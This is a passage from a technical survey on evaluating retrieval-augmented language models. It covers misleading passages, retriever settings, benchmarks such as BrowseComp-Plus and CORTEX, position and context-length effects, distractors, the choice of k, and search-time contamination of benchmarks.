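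Yigit-Sert rated the confidence of each wrong answer as 0 if it was hedged, 1 if neutral and 2 if assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Because the scale ends at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages can't have averaged more than 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 must have been hedged. The same reasoning applies to Llama. The ratings suggest that with clean passages the models mostly became uncertain or failed to give an answer they had stored, while with false passages they usually stated an error firmly. Both count equally as losses, but a firmly stated error is more dangerous for a reader.

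The prompt probably contributed, because it told the models to answer from the passages and, if these conflicted, to choose the most reliable information. When three false passages agree, this instruction gives a model little basis for answering from memory instead. The test therefore measures how models behave when told to rely on documents, as Ha and colleagues' test with negated medical abstracts did.

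The sharp break that Yigit-Sert sees in Llama's results at two false passages, a jump from 47.9% to 58.3%, is a difference of only about five answers. The loss was also slightly smaller with three false passages than with two. The sample is too small to show that Llama is more easily misled than GPT-4o. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on questions about public companies, so larger models can be misled too.

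### Could the consumer-health study have shown a benefit?

*Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with and without retrieval. The questions covered diabetes and digestive and kidney diseases, and came from MedQuAD, a collection of health questions and answers from American government websites. The models did better without retrieval on three automatic measures (BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore) and in qualitative assessments. With retrieval, they were competitive only in specific areas, such as agreement with scientific consensus and avoiding harm.

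BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If a document leads a model to correct a dose from 50 to 5 milligrams, only one word changes and the score hardly moves. The score may even fall when the model uses the document to write an equally correct answer in different words. BERTScore is no more reliable, as it barely distinguished medical conclusions from their opposites in MedMeta.

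Nourbakhsh and colleagues also used MedQuAD. All five of their models scored between 15 and 19 on a 0-to-100 version of ROUGE, with or without retrieval. When answers share so little wording with the reference, differences in style can easily hide an improvement in substance.

The measures can't fully explain the poor results with retrieval, because the qualitative assessments in Fensore and colleagues' study also favoured the models without it. The search may have been poor. Its precision at five was 0.15, so on average fewer than one of the five retrieved passages was relevant. How bad this is depends on how many relevant passages existed. If there was only one per question, the best possible precision would be 0.20, and the search found that passage three times out of four. If there were many, the models mostly received irrelevant text. Testing the models with gold documents would show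 whether they could have used better passages.

Expert ratings on separate criteria can show effects that a single score would hide. In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, healthcare professionals rated answers to 100 consumer questions about eye health. Retrieval lowered the average rating for accuracy from 3.52 to 3.23 but raised the average rating for attributing claims to evidence from 1.86 to 2.48. Both changes were statistically significant.

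Retrieval can also improve accuracy on health questions. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (2025) reports improvements of up to 30% for smaller models on 150 questions from a test about medical misinformation. These questions have a definite right answer, so a model gets full credit when a document corrects its answer.

The contents of the collection matter as well. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, adding treatment guidelines slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and a 27-billion-parameter medical model. Sometimes the models declined to answer because the excerpts didn't cover the question, for instance when asked which cells HIV mainly infects. When the researchers removed the questions for which a model had responded that the guidelines lacked the information, retrieval improved Llama's answers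 to complex questions but still made its answers to simple ones worse.

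## How much of the result depends on the retriever?

In the HIV test, models sometimes declined to answer because the treatment guidelines didn't cover the question. A better retriever couldn't have helped, because the answer wasn't in the collection. Three different failures can leave a model without the evidence it needs:

- The collection lacks the answer.
- The collection contains the answer, but the retriever misses it.
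- The retriever finds relevant passages, but they don't say enough to answer the question.

For the harmonica question, the collection might have no article on Tommy Morgan. The retriever might rank the article fortieth when the model sees only five passages. Or it might return a passage saying that Morgan played on many television themes, without naming *The Rockford Files*. An evaluator has to check each stage separately to tell these cases apart.

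### Hit rate and recall

The hit rate at k is the share of questions for which at least one linked document appears in the top k results. Recall at k is calculated for each question and then averaged:

recall at k = linked documents in the top k / all linked documents for the question

If a question needs three articles and the top ten results include only two of them, the question counts as a hit and its recall is 67%, but the model still lacks a fact it needs. Hit rates therefore overstate how well search works when questions combine several facts.

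*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measures the difference on 2,255 questions about news, each linked to two to four facts from different articles. The retriever compares vectors to search 6,296 passages cut from 609 articles.

| k | At least one linked fact found | Every linked fact found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

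Four questions in five lacked at least one linked fact, even though the hit rate at k = 10 was 82%. Some of the missing facts may have appeared in other articles that nobody had linked.

### Do the passages say enough?

When a question has no linked documents, evaluators often check whether the retrieved text contains the listed answer. This is a weak test of usefulness, because a passage can contain those words without answering the question, as may have happened in Pandey's test. A useful document can also lack the exact answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how many publications a researcher has. The listed answer is "7", but the researcher's web page lists seven papers without stating the number.

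Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a different test. A question has sufficient context if the supplied text has enough information to support a plausible answer. For the question "Which country does Ali live in?", the text "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The test doesn't use the listed answer, so text that supports a false answer can also pass.

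The researchers labelled the texts in 115 difficult examples by hand as sufficient or insufficient, then compared several automatic checks with those labels. Searching the text for the listed answer agreed with the labels 80.9% of the time. This check missed about a quarter of the sufficient texts, and 13% of the texts it accepted were insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example but not the listed answer, agreed with the labels 93.0% of the time.

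An evaluator can use these labels to sort the errors. If the answer is wrong even though the text was sufficient, the model probably failed to use the text. If the text was insufficient, the problem began with the collection or the search. Joren and colleagues found that larger models such as GPT-4o did well with sufficient text but often gave wrong answers instead of declining when the text was insufficient. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often failed even with sufficient text.

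Leading models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these correct answers to memory. Others came from lucky guesses on yes/no questions or from combining a fragment of evidence with what the model already knew. A system that refuses to answer whenever the text is insufficient will therefore lose correct answers. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence worked better, raising accuracy on the questions that models attempted by up to 2–10%.

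Documents also made the models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. A model that declines every closed-book question is probably responding to the prompt, so Gemini's figures are weak evidence about its stored knowledge. OLMo 3.1 32B, a later model, often refused to answer in Huq and colleagues' test, so later models don't always answer too readily.

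### Changing only the retriever: BrowseComp-Plus

Changing the retriever in OKBench moved one model's score by 24 points. BrowseComp-Plus makes the same comparison for many models on much harder questions. Chen, Ma and colleagues built it from BrowseComp by adding a fixed collection of documents that contains the evidence.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking the pages, marking the supporting text and looking for missing evidence. The researchers kept 830 of the 1,266 questions, dropping the others mostly because they couldn't obtain or verify all the evidence. They added distractors by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and collecting Google results for them. The collection has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1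 evidence documents, of which 2.9 contain the final answer.

Each model wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. The table shows accuracy with BM25 and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a retriever that compares vectors.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
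| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |

Every model improved, but by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 with BM25 but lower than all three with the other retriever, so the ranking of these models depended on the retriever.

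GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly when its prompt contained all the evidence documents. Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% correctly with the evidence in its prompt, but only 10.4% when it had to search, even with the better retriever. Its low score comes mainly from how it searched, since it made about one search per question while GPT-5 made about 22. Searching models also saw only the opening of each document, while the prompts with evidence contained whole documents. This accounts for some of the gap, because GPT-4.1's search score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open full documents.

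A retriever's standalone score can also be a poor guide to how well an agent will do with it. BM25 found 1.2% of the evidence documents in its top five results when the query was the complete question. GPT-5 found 61.7% with BM25 across its searches, because it broke the question into parts and tried new queries.

#### Does the collection's size matter?

Chen, Ma and colleagues repeated part of the test after adding educational web pages, which enlarged the collection almost a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents. They conclude that the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same. But for Qwen3-32B, the advantage of the vector-based retriever over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They used only two weak models in this repeat, so the effect on a model such as GPT-5 is unknown.

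#### Was BM25 set up well?

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, found that BM25's low scores on BrowseComp-Plus depended heavily on its settings. BM25 adds up a score for each query word that a document contains:

score = Σ idf · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L))

Here idf is larger for rarer words, f is how often the word appears in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The setting k₁ (unrelated to the k in "top k") controls how much repeated mentions add. The setting b controls the correction for length, which has no effect when b = 0. At b = 1, a document twice as long as average needs twice as many mentions of a word to get the same score as an average-length document.

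The original test used k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, which corrects too little for a collection of long web pages. Meng and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, several versions of BM25:

| What BM25 searched | Settings | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 25.9% |
| Whole documents | k₁ = 10, b = 1 | 50.6% |
| First 512 tokens of each document | k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 51.3% |
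| Passages of up to 250 words | k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 57.2% |
| Passages, with reranking | k₁ = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 68.9% |

In reranking, a second model scores each of the retriever's top results against the query and reorders them. Here it reordered the top 50 passages, and the agent received the five ranked highest. This small agent came close to the 70.1% that GPT-5 scored with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

With Qwen3-Embedding-8B searching whole documents, gpt-oss-20b scored 42.1%, well above the first version of BM25 and well below the others. The gains in the original table therefore show the benefit of replacing a poorly configured BM25, but can't show that comparing vectors is better than matching words. Meng and colleagues chose the settings in the second row using the test questions, which may have inflated that result. The passage searches used the original settings, so their results don't have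 this problem.

The way the agents wrote queries also favoured BM25, which matches exact words. For example, one of gpt-oss-20b's queries was the quoted string "90+7" followed by "attendance 61700". Many vector-based retrievers are trained on questions written as sentences, and these retrievers improved significantly when the researchers had a model rewrite the queries in that form.

### One search or several: CORTEX

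In the CORTEX benchmark, each question has its own pool of 6,000 documents. Half come from the two subject areas of the gold documents and half from two random areas, so the pool contains many texts on related topics. The search tool gives equal weight to BM25 and vector similarity. A model can retrieve up to five passages at a time, either once or in up to three rounds.

GPT-5.4 scored 96.1% on bridge questions with the gold documents, but it also wrote the questions and judged the answers, which may have helped it. Any such advantage wasn't enough to put it ahead on comparison questions, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.7% with the gold documents and GPT-5.4 scored 94.5%.

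The table shows how accuracy changed when models could search several times instead of once. Each hit rate is the share of bridge questions for which the model found at least one of the two gold documents.

| Model | Change on bridge questions (points) | Change on comparison questions (points) | Hit rate, one search | Hit rate, several searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +24.9 | +19.6 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
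| Claude Opus 4.6 | +11.6 | +16.1 | 20.6% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.9 | +18.4 | 22.7% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +10.1 | +18.8 | 23.1% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | +6.9 | +5.0 | 33.4% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.6 | −0.9 | 20.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | +3.2 | 24.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −13.2 | −13.7 | 38.4% | 14.1% |

Repeated search helped most models but clearly harmed Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose hit rate fell from 38.4% with a single search to 14.1% with several. The researchers suggest that its first query was already very good and that later rounds added distracting text. But *CORTEX* describes the hit rate for several searches as cumulative, so adding rounds to an equally good first search could only raise it. The model's first search must therefore have been worse when further rounds were available, perhaps because it wrote a different query or asked for fewer passages.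 Giving the model the results of its single search and then letting it continue would show whether the extra rounds themselves do any harm.

Some of the accuracy scores are also higher than the hit rates can explain. With one search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 65.7% of bridge questions correctly. If it had answered every question with a hit correctly and matched its closed-book score (28.1%) on the others, it would have scored 38.4 + 0.616 × 28.1 = 55.7%. The remaining ten points probably came from documents that nobody had linked, or from partial evidence that helped the model to remember or guess.

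### Is the problem search or reading?

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* also compares answers from search with answers from gold articles, on 50 of its news questions. In the gold condition, models received all the articles linked to a question and 20 others. In the search condition, they received the top k passages from the whole collection. These are the shares of correct answers when the models also had to cite their evidence:

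| Model | Search, k = 10 | Search, k = 200 | Gold articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The 26-point gap for GPT-5 at k = 10 is only 13 questions. The researchers acknowledge that the document pools also differ. The retriever had to search 609 articles, while the gold condition included fewer than 30. The gap therefore reflects the difficulty of both finding the right articles and picking the right passages from them.

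A second test removes this difference by using the same 11 research papers in both conditions. On 38 answerable questions, five models scored 5 to 13 points higher with all the papers than with the best version of retrieval. This gap was smaller than in the news test.

Missing facts don't explain every error. At k = 200, the passages contained every linked fact for 90% of the news questions, yet GPT-5 scored ten points below its gold result. With so few questions, this could be chance, but a longer prompt full of fragments may also be harder to use. At k = 10, only 28% of the questions had every linked fact in the prompt, so GPT-5 must have answered at least 32% of them correctly without the full set.

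Search was the larger obstacle to correct answers, but the models' reading was less reliable than the title suggests. Even when given the gold articles, GPT-5 gave a correct answer and cited every supporting line for only 28% of the questions, and Sonnet 4.5 did so for 8%.

### A fixed retriever or free search?

Evaluators can compare models by giving them all the same retriever, but the choice of retriever may favour some models. In the tests by Meng and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b beat GLM-4.7-Flash by 57.2% to 44.5% when both used BM25 on passages. When both used ColBERT v2 on documents and could open the full text, gpt-oss-20b scored 53.8% and GLM-4.7-Flash scored 53.5%. GLM-4.7-Flash accepts longer prompts, so it probably benefited more from being able to read whole documents.

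Letting each model search in its own way avoids imposing an unsuitable tool, but a higher score may then come from the search system instead of the model. Evaluators can also keep the documents fixed and leave the method free. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes agents that search the BrowseComp-Plus collection with ordinary terminal commands, without any index. What a difference in scores can show depends on what the systems share:

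| What the systems share | What a higher score supports |
|---|---|
| The same passages | This model answers better from these passages |
| The same search tool | This model searches and answers better with this tool |
| The same collection, but different search methods | This system makes better use of these documents |
| Only the questions, with live web search | This whole system did better at the time of the test |

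Comparing how well models read requires giving them all the same passages or the gold documents. An evaluation of a finished product should use the search system its users will have. Testing each model with at least two retrievers shows whether the models' ranking depends on the choice of retriever.

A fixed collection should also be large enough to make search realistic. *CMASS* (2026) moves questions from existing benchmarks onto ClimbMix, 553 million web documents assembled for training language models. An evaluator could take a model trained on ClimbMix and compare its closed-book answers with the answers it gives when it can search the same text. *CORE* (2026) describes the BrowseComp part of this project, which keeps a question only if automatic checks, a separate agent and human reviewers confirm that the collection supports every step. These checks rule out the first kind of failure,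 in which the collection lacks the answer.

#### What to report

Rau, Déjean and colleagues (2024), in *BERGEN*, listed six earlier studies of retrieval-augmented models and found that no two used the same setup. Readers can't interpret a retrieval-augmented score, or compare it with another, without these details:

- **Collection and date:** what it contains, how many documents it has, when someone captured them and how the evaluator divided them. The studies in the list used versions of Wikipedia from 2016 to 2023. For live search, the report needs the dates of the test.
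- **Retriever:** its name, version and settings, and whether the model writes the queries. "BM25" alone could mean 25.9% or 57.2% for gpt-oss-20b.
- **k:** how many results each search returns and how much of each one the model sees. The studies in the list used between 1 and 100 results.
- **Reranking:** which model reorders the results and how many it considers. None of the six studies used reranking. For gpt-oss-20b, reranking 50 passages instead of ten raised accuracy from 63.1% to 68.9%.

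For agents, the report should also give the limit on searches and the software that runs the model. Meng and colleagues allowed 100 rounds and counted a question as wrong if the agent reached the limit. GPT-5.2 reached it on 354 of the 830 questions and scored 45.1%, although it answered about 79% of the others correctly. With the same retriever and documents, gpt-oss-20b scored 34.6% in the original test and about 42% in two later tests with newer versions of the software.

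## How do context length and irrelevant passages affect the score?

Raising k gives the retriever more chances to include the evidence, but it also makes the prompt longer and adds passages that don't answer the question. The relevant passage may end up among dozens of others, far from the question, and some of the text may not fit in the context window. A closed-book prompt has none of these problems, so the retrieval gain is the improvement from the evidence minus the harm from the rest of the prompt. That is the right figure for deciding whether to use retrieval, but an evaluator who wants to know why a gain is small has to measure that harm separately.

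### The position of the evidence

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. They used 2,655 items from Natural Questions and varied the position of the right passage from the start of the prompt to the end. Models usually did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with the right passage alone. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages. A version of the model that accepted prompts four times as long did no better on the same prompts.

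The effect is much smaller in recent models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 3.5 for Qwen3 8B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Gaps were often larger in other languages. For example, DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 6.2 points in Arabic.

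The smallest gaps may be noise, because the best of five scores minus the worst can't be negative, and 2.1 points is only about ten questions. This test was also easier than the original, because Li and colleagues filled the prompts with random documents, while Liu and colleagues used the passages that a retriever ranked highest among those without the answer. A model can rule out a random document by its topic alone, so GPT-5.2 might still have trouble when the passage with the answer is in the middle of 19 related ones that lack it.

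The best position for evidence also varies. *HELMET* (2024) reports that in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favoured text near the end, and evidence in the middle often worked better than evidence at the start. Position may matter less in ordinary retrieval than in these tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that the bias becomes marginal in ordinary retrieval because distractors also occupy the favoured positions.

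The position of the correct answer option can also affect the score. When Li and colleagues put the correct option under the same letter in every MMLU question, Qwen3 1.7B's score varied by 15.3 points depending on the letter, and GPT-5.2's by 3.6. A preference for certain letters may have contributed to the smallest models' low multiple-choice scores in OKBench.

#### Moving the question

Moving the question can lower the score far more than moving the evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt and filled the rest with other text. When the filler was about 64,000 tokens of other problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 98% in both positions. MiMo-v2-Flash's score did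 not drop when the filler was unrelated prose.

The four newest models mostly handled worked solutions as filler. But all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the filler was unanswered problems, although three reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues had concluded that reasoning makes models almost immune to position effects, but they moved the documents and the answer options, not the question. With unanswered problems as filler, the models may have been solving the wrong problem. Among the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the question was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

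Repeating the problem at the end of 8,000-token prompts brought all nine models within four points of their usual score when the problem comes last. A retrieval test should therefore put the question in the same place in every condition, preferably last.

### The size of the relevant passage

A long passage is easier for models to find among distractors than a short one. *Lost in the Haystack* (Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues, 2025) used small, medium and large versions of the gold text for each question and hid them among roughly 20,000 tokens of distractors. On biomedical questions, replacing the small version with the large one raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 48% to 73%, GPT-4o from 77% to 98% and Llama 3.1 405B from 74% to 92%. Without distractors, all three models scored at least 96% with either version.

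Small passages were also more sensitive to position. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94% when the small version came first and 33% when it was near the end. With the large version, its score fell from 84% to 65%.

The small and large biomedical versions differ in repetition as well as size. The small one is a single sentence that states the answer. The large one adds a database query and the rows it returned, so it repeats the answer and the name in the question. This repetition may have helped more than the length. The Natural Questions part is a better test of size because it expands a sentence to its paragraph and then to the neighbouring paragraphs. Scores there also rose with size, but position mattered less.

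A short excerpt that works well in a gold-document test can therefore be harder to pick out in a retrieval test.

### Length without distraction

A longer context can lower a model's accuracy even when the model finds the evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler into short problems, between the information and the question. They checked separately whether the models could copy out the information and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, about as often as with the short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%.

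The filler in that test was a set of essays, which might have distracted the model. The researchers therefore replaced the essays with blank spaces, and then masked the filler so that the model could read only the information and the question. The masked tokens still counted towards the distance between the information and the question. The table shows accuracy in % with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

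| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama 3.1 8B, masked | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral 7B, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The models could read the same words in both conditions, so distraction can't explain the losses. Du and colleagues link the losses to training, which may not prepare a model well for such distances. But a long masked gap is also an unusual input. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with masking and only 19.4 with spaces, so the masked results probably exaggerate the effect of ordinary text of the same length.

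Blank spaces hurt the scores of larger commercial models less. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school maths. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU but no more than six on the other tasks, which looks more like an unusual reaction to one prompt format than a general weakness.

Shortening the prompt recovered much of the loss. The researchers had Mistral copy out the relevant information and then answer from the copy in a new prompt. This raised its score on school maths with 26,250 tokens of filler essays from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it had scored without filler.

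### Which irrelevant passages do harm?

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt's length constant. They started with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs for each MuSiQue question, two to four of which contained the evidence. They then removed distractors and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from their source articles. Most models scored 5–10% better with fewer documents, while Qwen2's score hardly changed.

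When the distractors were random paragraphs, the large models did better with more documents. One reason may be that random paragraphs are easier to ignore than the extra text from the relevant articles that they replaced.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, compared related and random documents directly. They asked 270 questions about long reports and gave models the right report alone or with two or four others. The random documents were distractors for other questions, so the two kinds were similar in length and origin. These are the accuracies in %:

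| Model | Report alone | Two related | Two random | Four related | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Adding four random documents roughly tripled the length of the prompt but lowered GPT-5 mini's score by only 1.5 points, while adding four related documents lowered it by 5.6. Across the two- and four-document prompts, the difference between related and random documents was statistically significant for GPT-5 mini, but the other two models showed no consistent difference. The prompts were also not matched exactly in length, since the median prompt with two related documents was 11% longer than the one with two random documents.

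A retriever's mistakes are usually of the related kind. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a single irrelevant passage is. They told a model to decline if the passage lacked the answer, and calculated:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

For the harmonica question, a passage about the composers of the theme might score close to 1 if the model tends to name one of them, while a passage about volcanoes should score close to 0. The irrelevant passages that retrievers ranked highest had the largest effect on average, and reranking increased the effect among the top five. A better retriever can therefore supply both more evidence and irrelevant passages that are more misleading. The evidence can still help more than those passages hurt, as it did when reranking raised gpt-oss-20b's score on BrowseComp-Plus.

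### How robust are models to ordinary search results?

*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,500 questions, using real search results instead of constructed prompts. Each question came with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages, ordered best first, best last or shuffled. The study measured how often a model's answer with passages was at least as good as its closed-book answer, how often adding more passages did no harm, and how consistent the answers were across orders. Every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

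The first measure is more lenient than it looks, because it includes questions that the model already gets wrong, where retrieval can't lower the score. Mistral Large lost a correct answer on about 14% of the questions and did worse with retrieval than without it. If it answered 60% of the questions correctly without retrieval, it lost nearly a quarter of those correct answers (14 / 60).

The order of the passages made little difference to average scores. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top passage first, and the others did best with it last, next to the question. Order affected individual answers more. When Cao and colleagues counted the best of the three orders for each question, scores rose considerably, though some of that rise would come from having three attempts at each question.

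### Choosing k

Most of these models improved as k increased, as GPT-5 did in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. But scores can level off early. Liu and colleagues found that going from 20 passages to 50 added only about 1.5 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, although the retriever was still finding more answers. In MedMeta, ten abstracts were barely more useful than five.

The best k depends on how fast the retriever finds new evidence and how fast the model gets worse at using it. Let h be the share of questions whose evidence is in the top k, u the share of those that the model answers correctly, and m the share of the remaining questions that it answers correctly anyway. Then:

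score = h × u + (1 − h) × m

Suppose that two models use the same retriever and that m is 10% for both. Model B gets worse more quickly as the prompt grows:

| k | h | u, model A | Score, model A | u, model B | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 42.0% | 90% | 42.0% |
| 5 | 65% | 86% | 59.4% | 80% | 55.5% |
| 10 | 75% | 82% | 64.0% | 72% | 56.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 77% | 64.9% | 62% | 52.6% |
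| 50 | 88% | 70% | 62.8% | 48% | 43.4% |

The best of these values is 20 for model A and 10 for model B. Going from 10 to 20 brings in the evidence for another 7% of the questions. For model A, this adds 0.07 × (77 − 10) = 4.7 points, while the drop in u from 82% to 77% subtracts 0.75 × 5 = 3.8 points on the questions that already had their evidence. For model B, the same step adds 3.6 points and subtracts 7.5.

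As with other retriever settings, an evaluator should choose k on a separate set of questions.

### Controls

Extra conditions can separate the costs of a long prompt. In this invented example, every prompt except "question only" and "gold only" has the same length:

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question only | 30% |
| Question and unrelated filler | 28% |
| Question and distractors | 22% |
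| Gold only | 90% |
| Gold and unrelated filler | 86% |
| Gold and distractors | 78% |
| Retrieved passages | 60% |

The retrieved score is 30 points below the gold-only score. About four of these points come from length and eight more from distractors. Most of the other 18 probably come from evidence that the search missed.

The distractor-only condition measures how well the model answers from memory when given only misleading passages. Here the score is six points lower with distractors than with filler, either because the model takes wrong answers from the distractors or because it declines to answer more often. Bianchi and colleagues also used this condition to confirm that their distractors didn't give the answers away. A score well above the closed-book score would suggest that they did.

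No filler is completely neutral. Blank spaces can confuse a model, and unanswered questions can lead it to answer the wrong one. Unrelated prose of the same length is a reasonable default, and repeating the test with a second type of filler shows whether the choice affects the score. Shuffling the passages several times and averaging the scores keeps the result from depending on one lucky ordering.

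Evaluators should also report how many prompts were truncated, what was removed and how often that included linked evidence. When the passages exceeded a model's limit, Cao and colleagues dropped the lowest-ranked ones, so "100 passages" could mean fewer for some models. Other software may cut the end of the prompt, which could remove the question. Reasoning also takes up space in the context window. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 slightly less filler than the other models because its service reserved up to half of the 128,000-token limit for output.

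#### Why an equal budget can still favour one model

Giving every model the same number of tokens prevents one from receiving more evidence than another. Giving them the same passages matches the evidence more closely, because models divide text into tokens differently. But the same prompt can still be easy for one model and hard for another. With 30,000 blank spaces between the numbers and the question, Llama 3.1 8B lost 48 points on the addition task, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost none. Difficulty can also depend on the prompt lengths used in training. Liu and colleagues found that the score of Google's Flan-UL2 varied by only 1.9 points with the position of the relevant passage when prompts stayed within the 2,048 tokens it had been trained on. With longer prompts, it did worse when the passage was in the middle, like other models.

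In the invented example, models A and B tie when they receive one passage, but A leads by 19.4 points when both receive 50. When each model receives the number of passages (k) at which it scores best, A leads by 8.4 points. The 50-passage result fairly measures how well the models handle 50 passages, but it exaggerates the difference for a user who can choose k. Reporting scores both at the same k and at each model's best k lets readers use the comparison that fits their case.

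## What happens when the search returns the benchmark's own answers?

An agent that searches the web for the harmonica player on *The Rockford Files* theme may find the Wikipedia article on Tommy Morgan, the evidence the question writers had in mind. It may also find a page that lists the test's questions with their answers. Search-time contamination occurs when a search returns material from the benchmark itself. The agent can then copy the answer, so its score no longer shows whether it could have found the evidence or worked out the answer.

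A model may instead have memorized the benchmark's answers in training, which can raise both the closed-book score and the score with documents. An answer that turns up in a search raises only the score with documents. Suppose that a model answers 30% of the questions correctly from memory and 50% with a clean search. Now suppose that the answers to a typical 5% of the questions leak, and that the model gets these right whenever it has the leaked answer:

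| Where the answers leaked | Closed-book | With search | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Training text | 33.5% | 52.5% | 19.0 |
| Search results | 30.0% | 52.5% | 22.5 |

Both leaks raise the search score by the same amount, but the first makes retrieval look slightly less useful and the second makes it look more useful.

Leaks in search results change as websites and search indexes change, so two evaluators who run the same test a month apart may encounter different leaks. But these leaks are easier to study than leaks in training, because the agent's log can record which pages it received, and an evaluator can block those pages and rerun the test.

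### The first measurements

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on SimpleQA and two harder benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA. HLE has 2,500 questions written by experts, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A program flagged an answer as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a page from the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face with the benchmark's name in its address.

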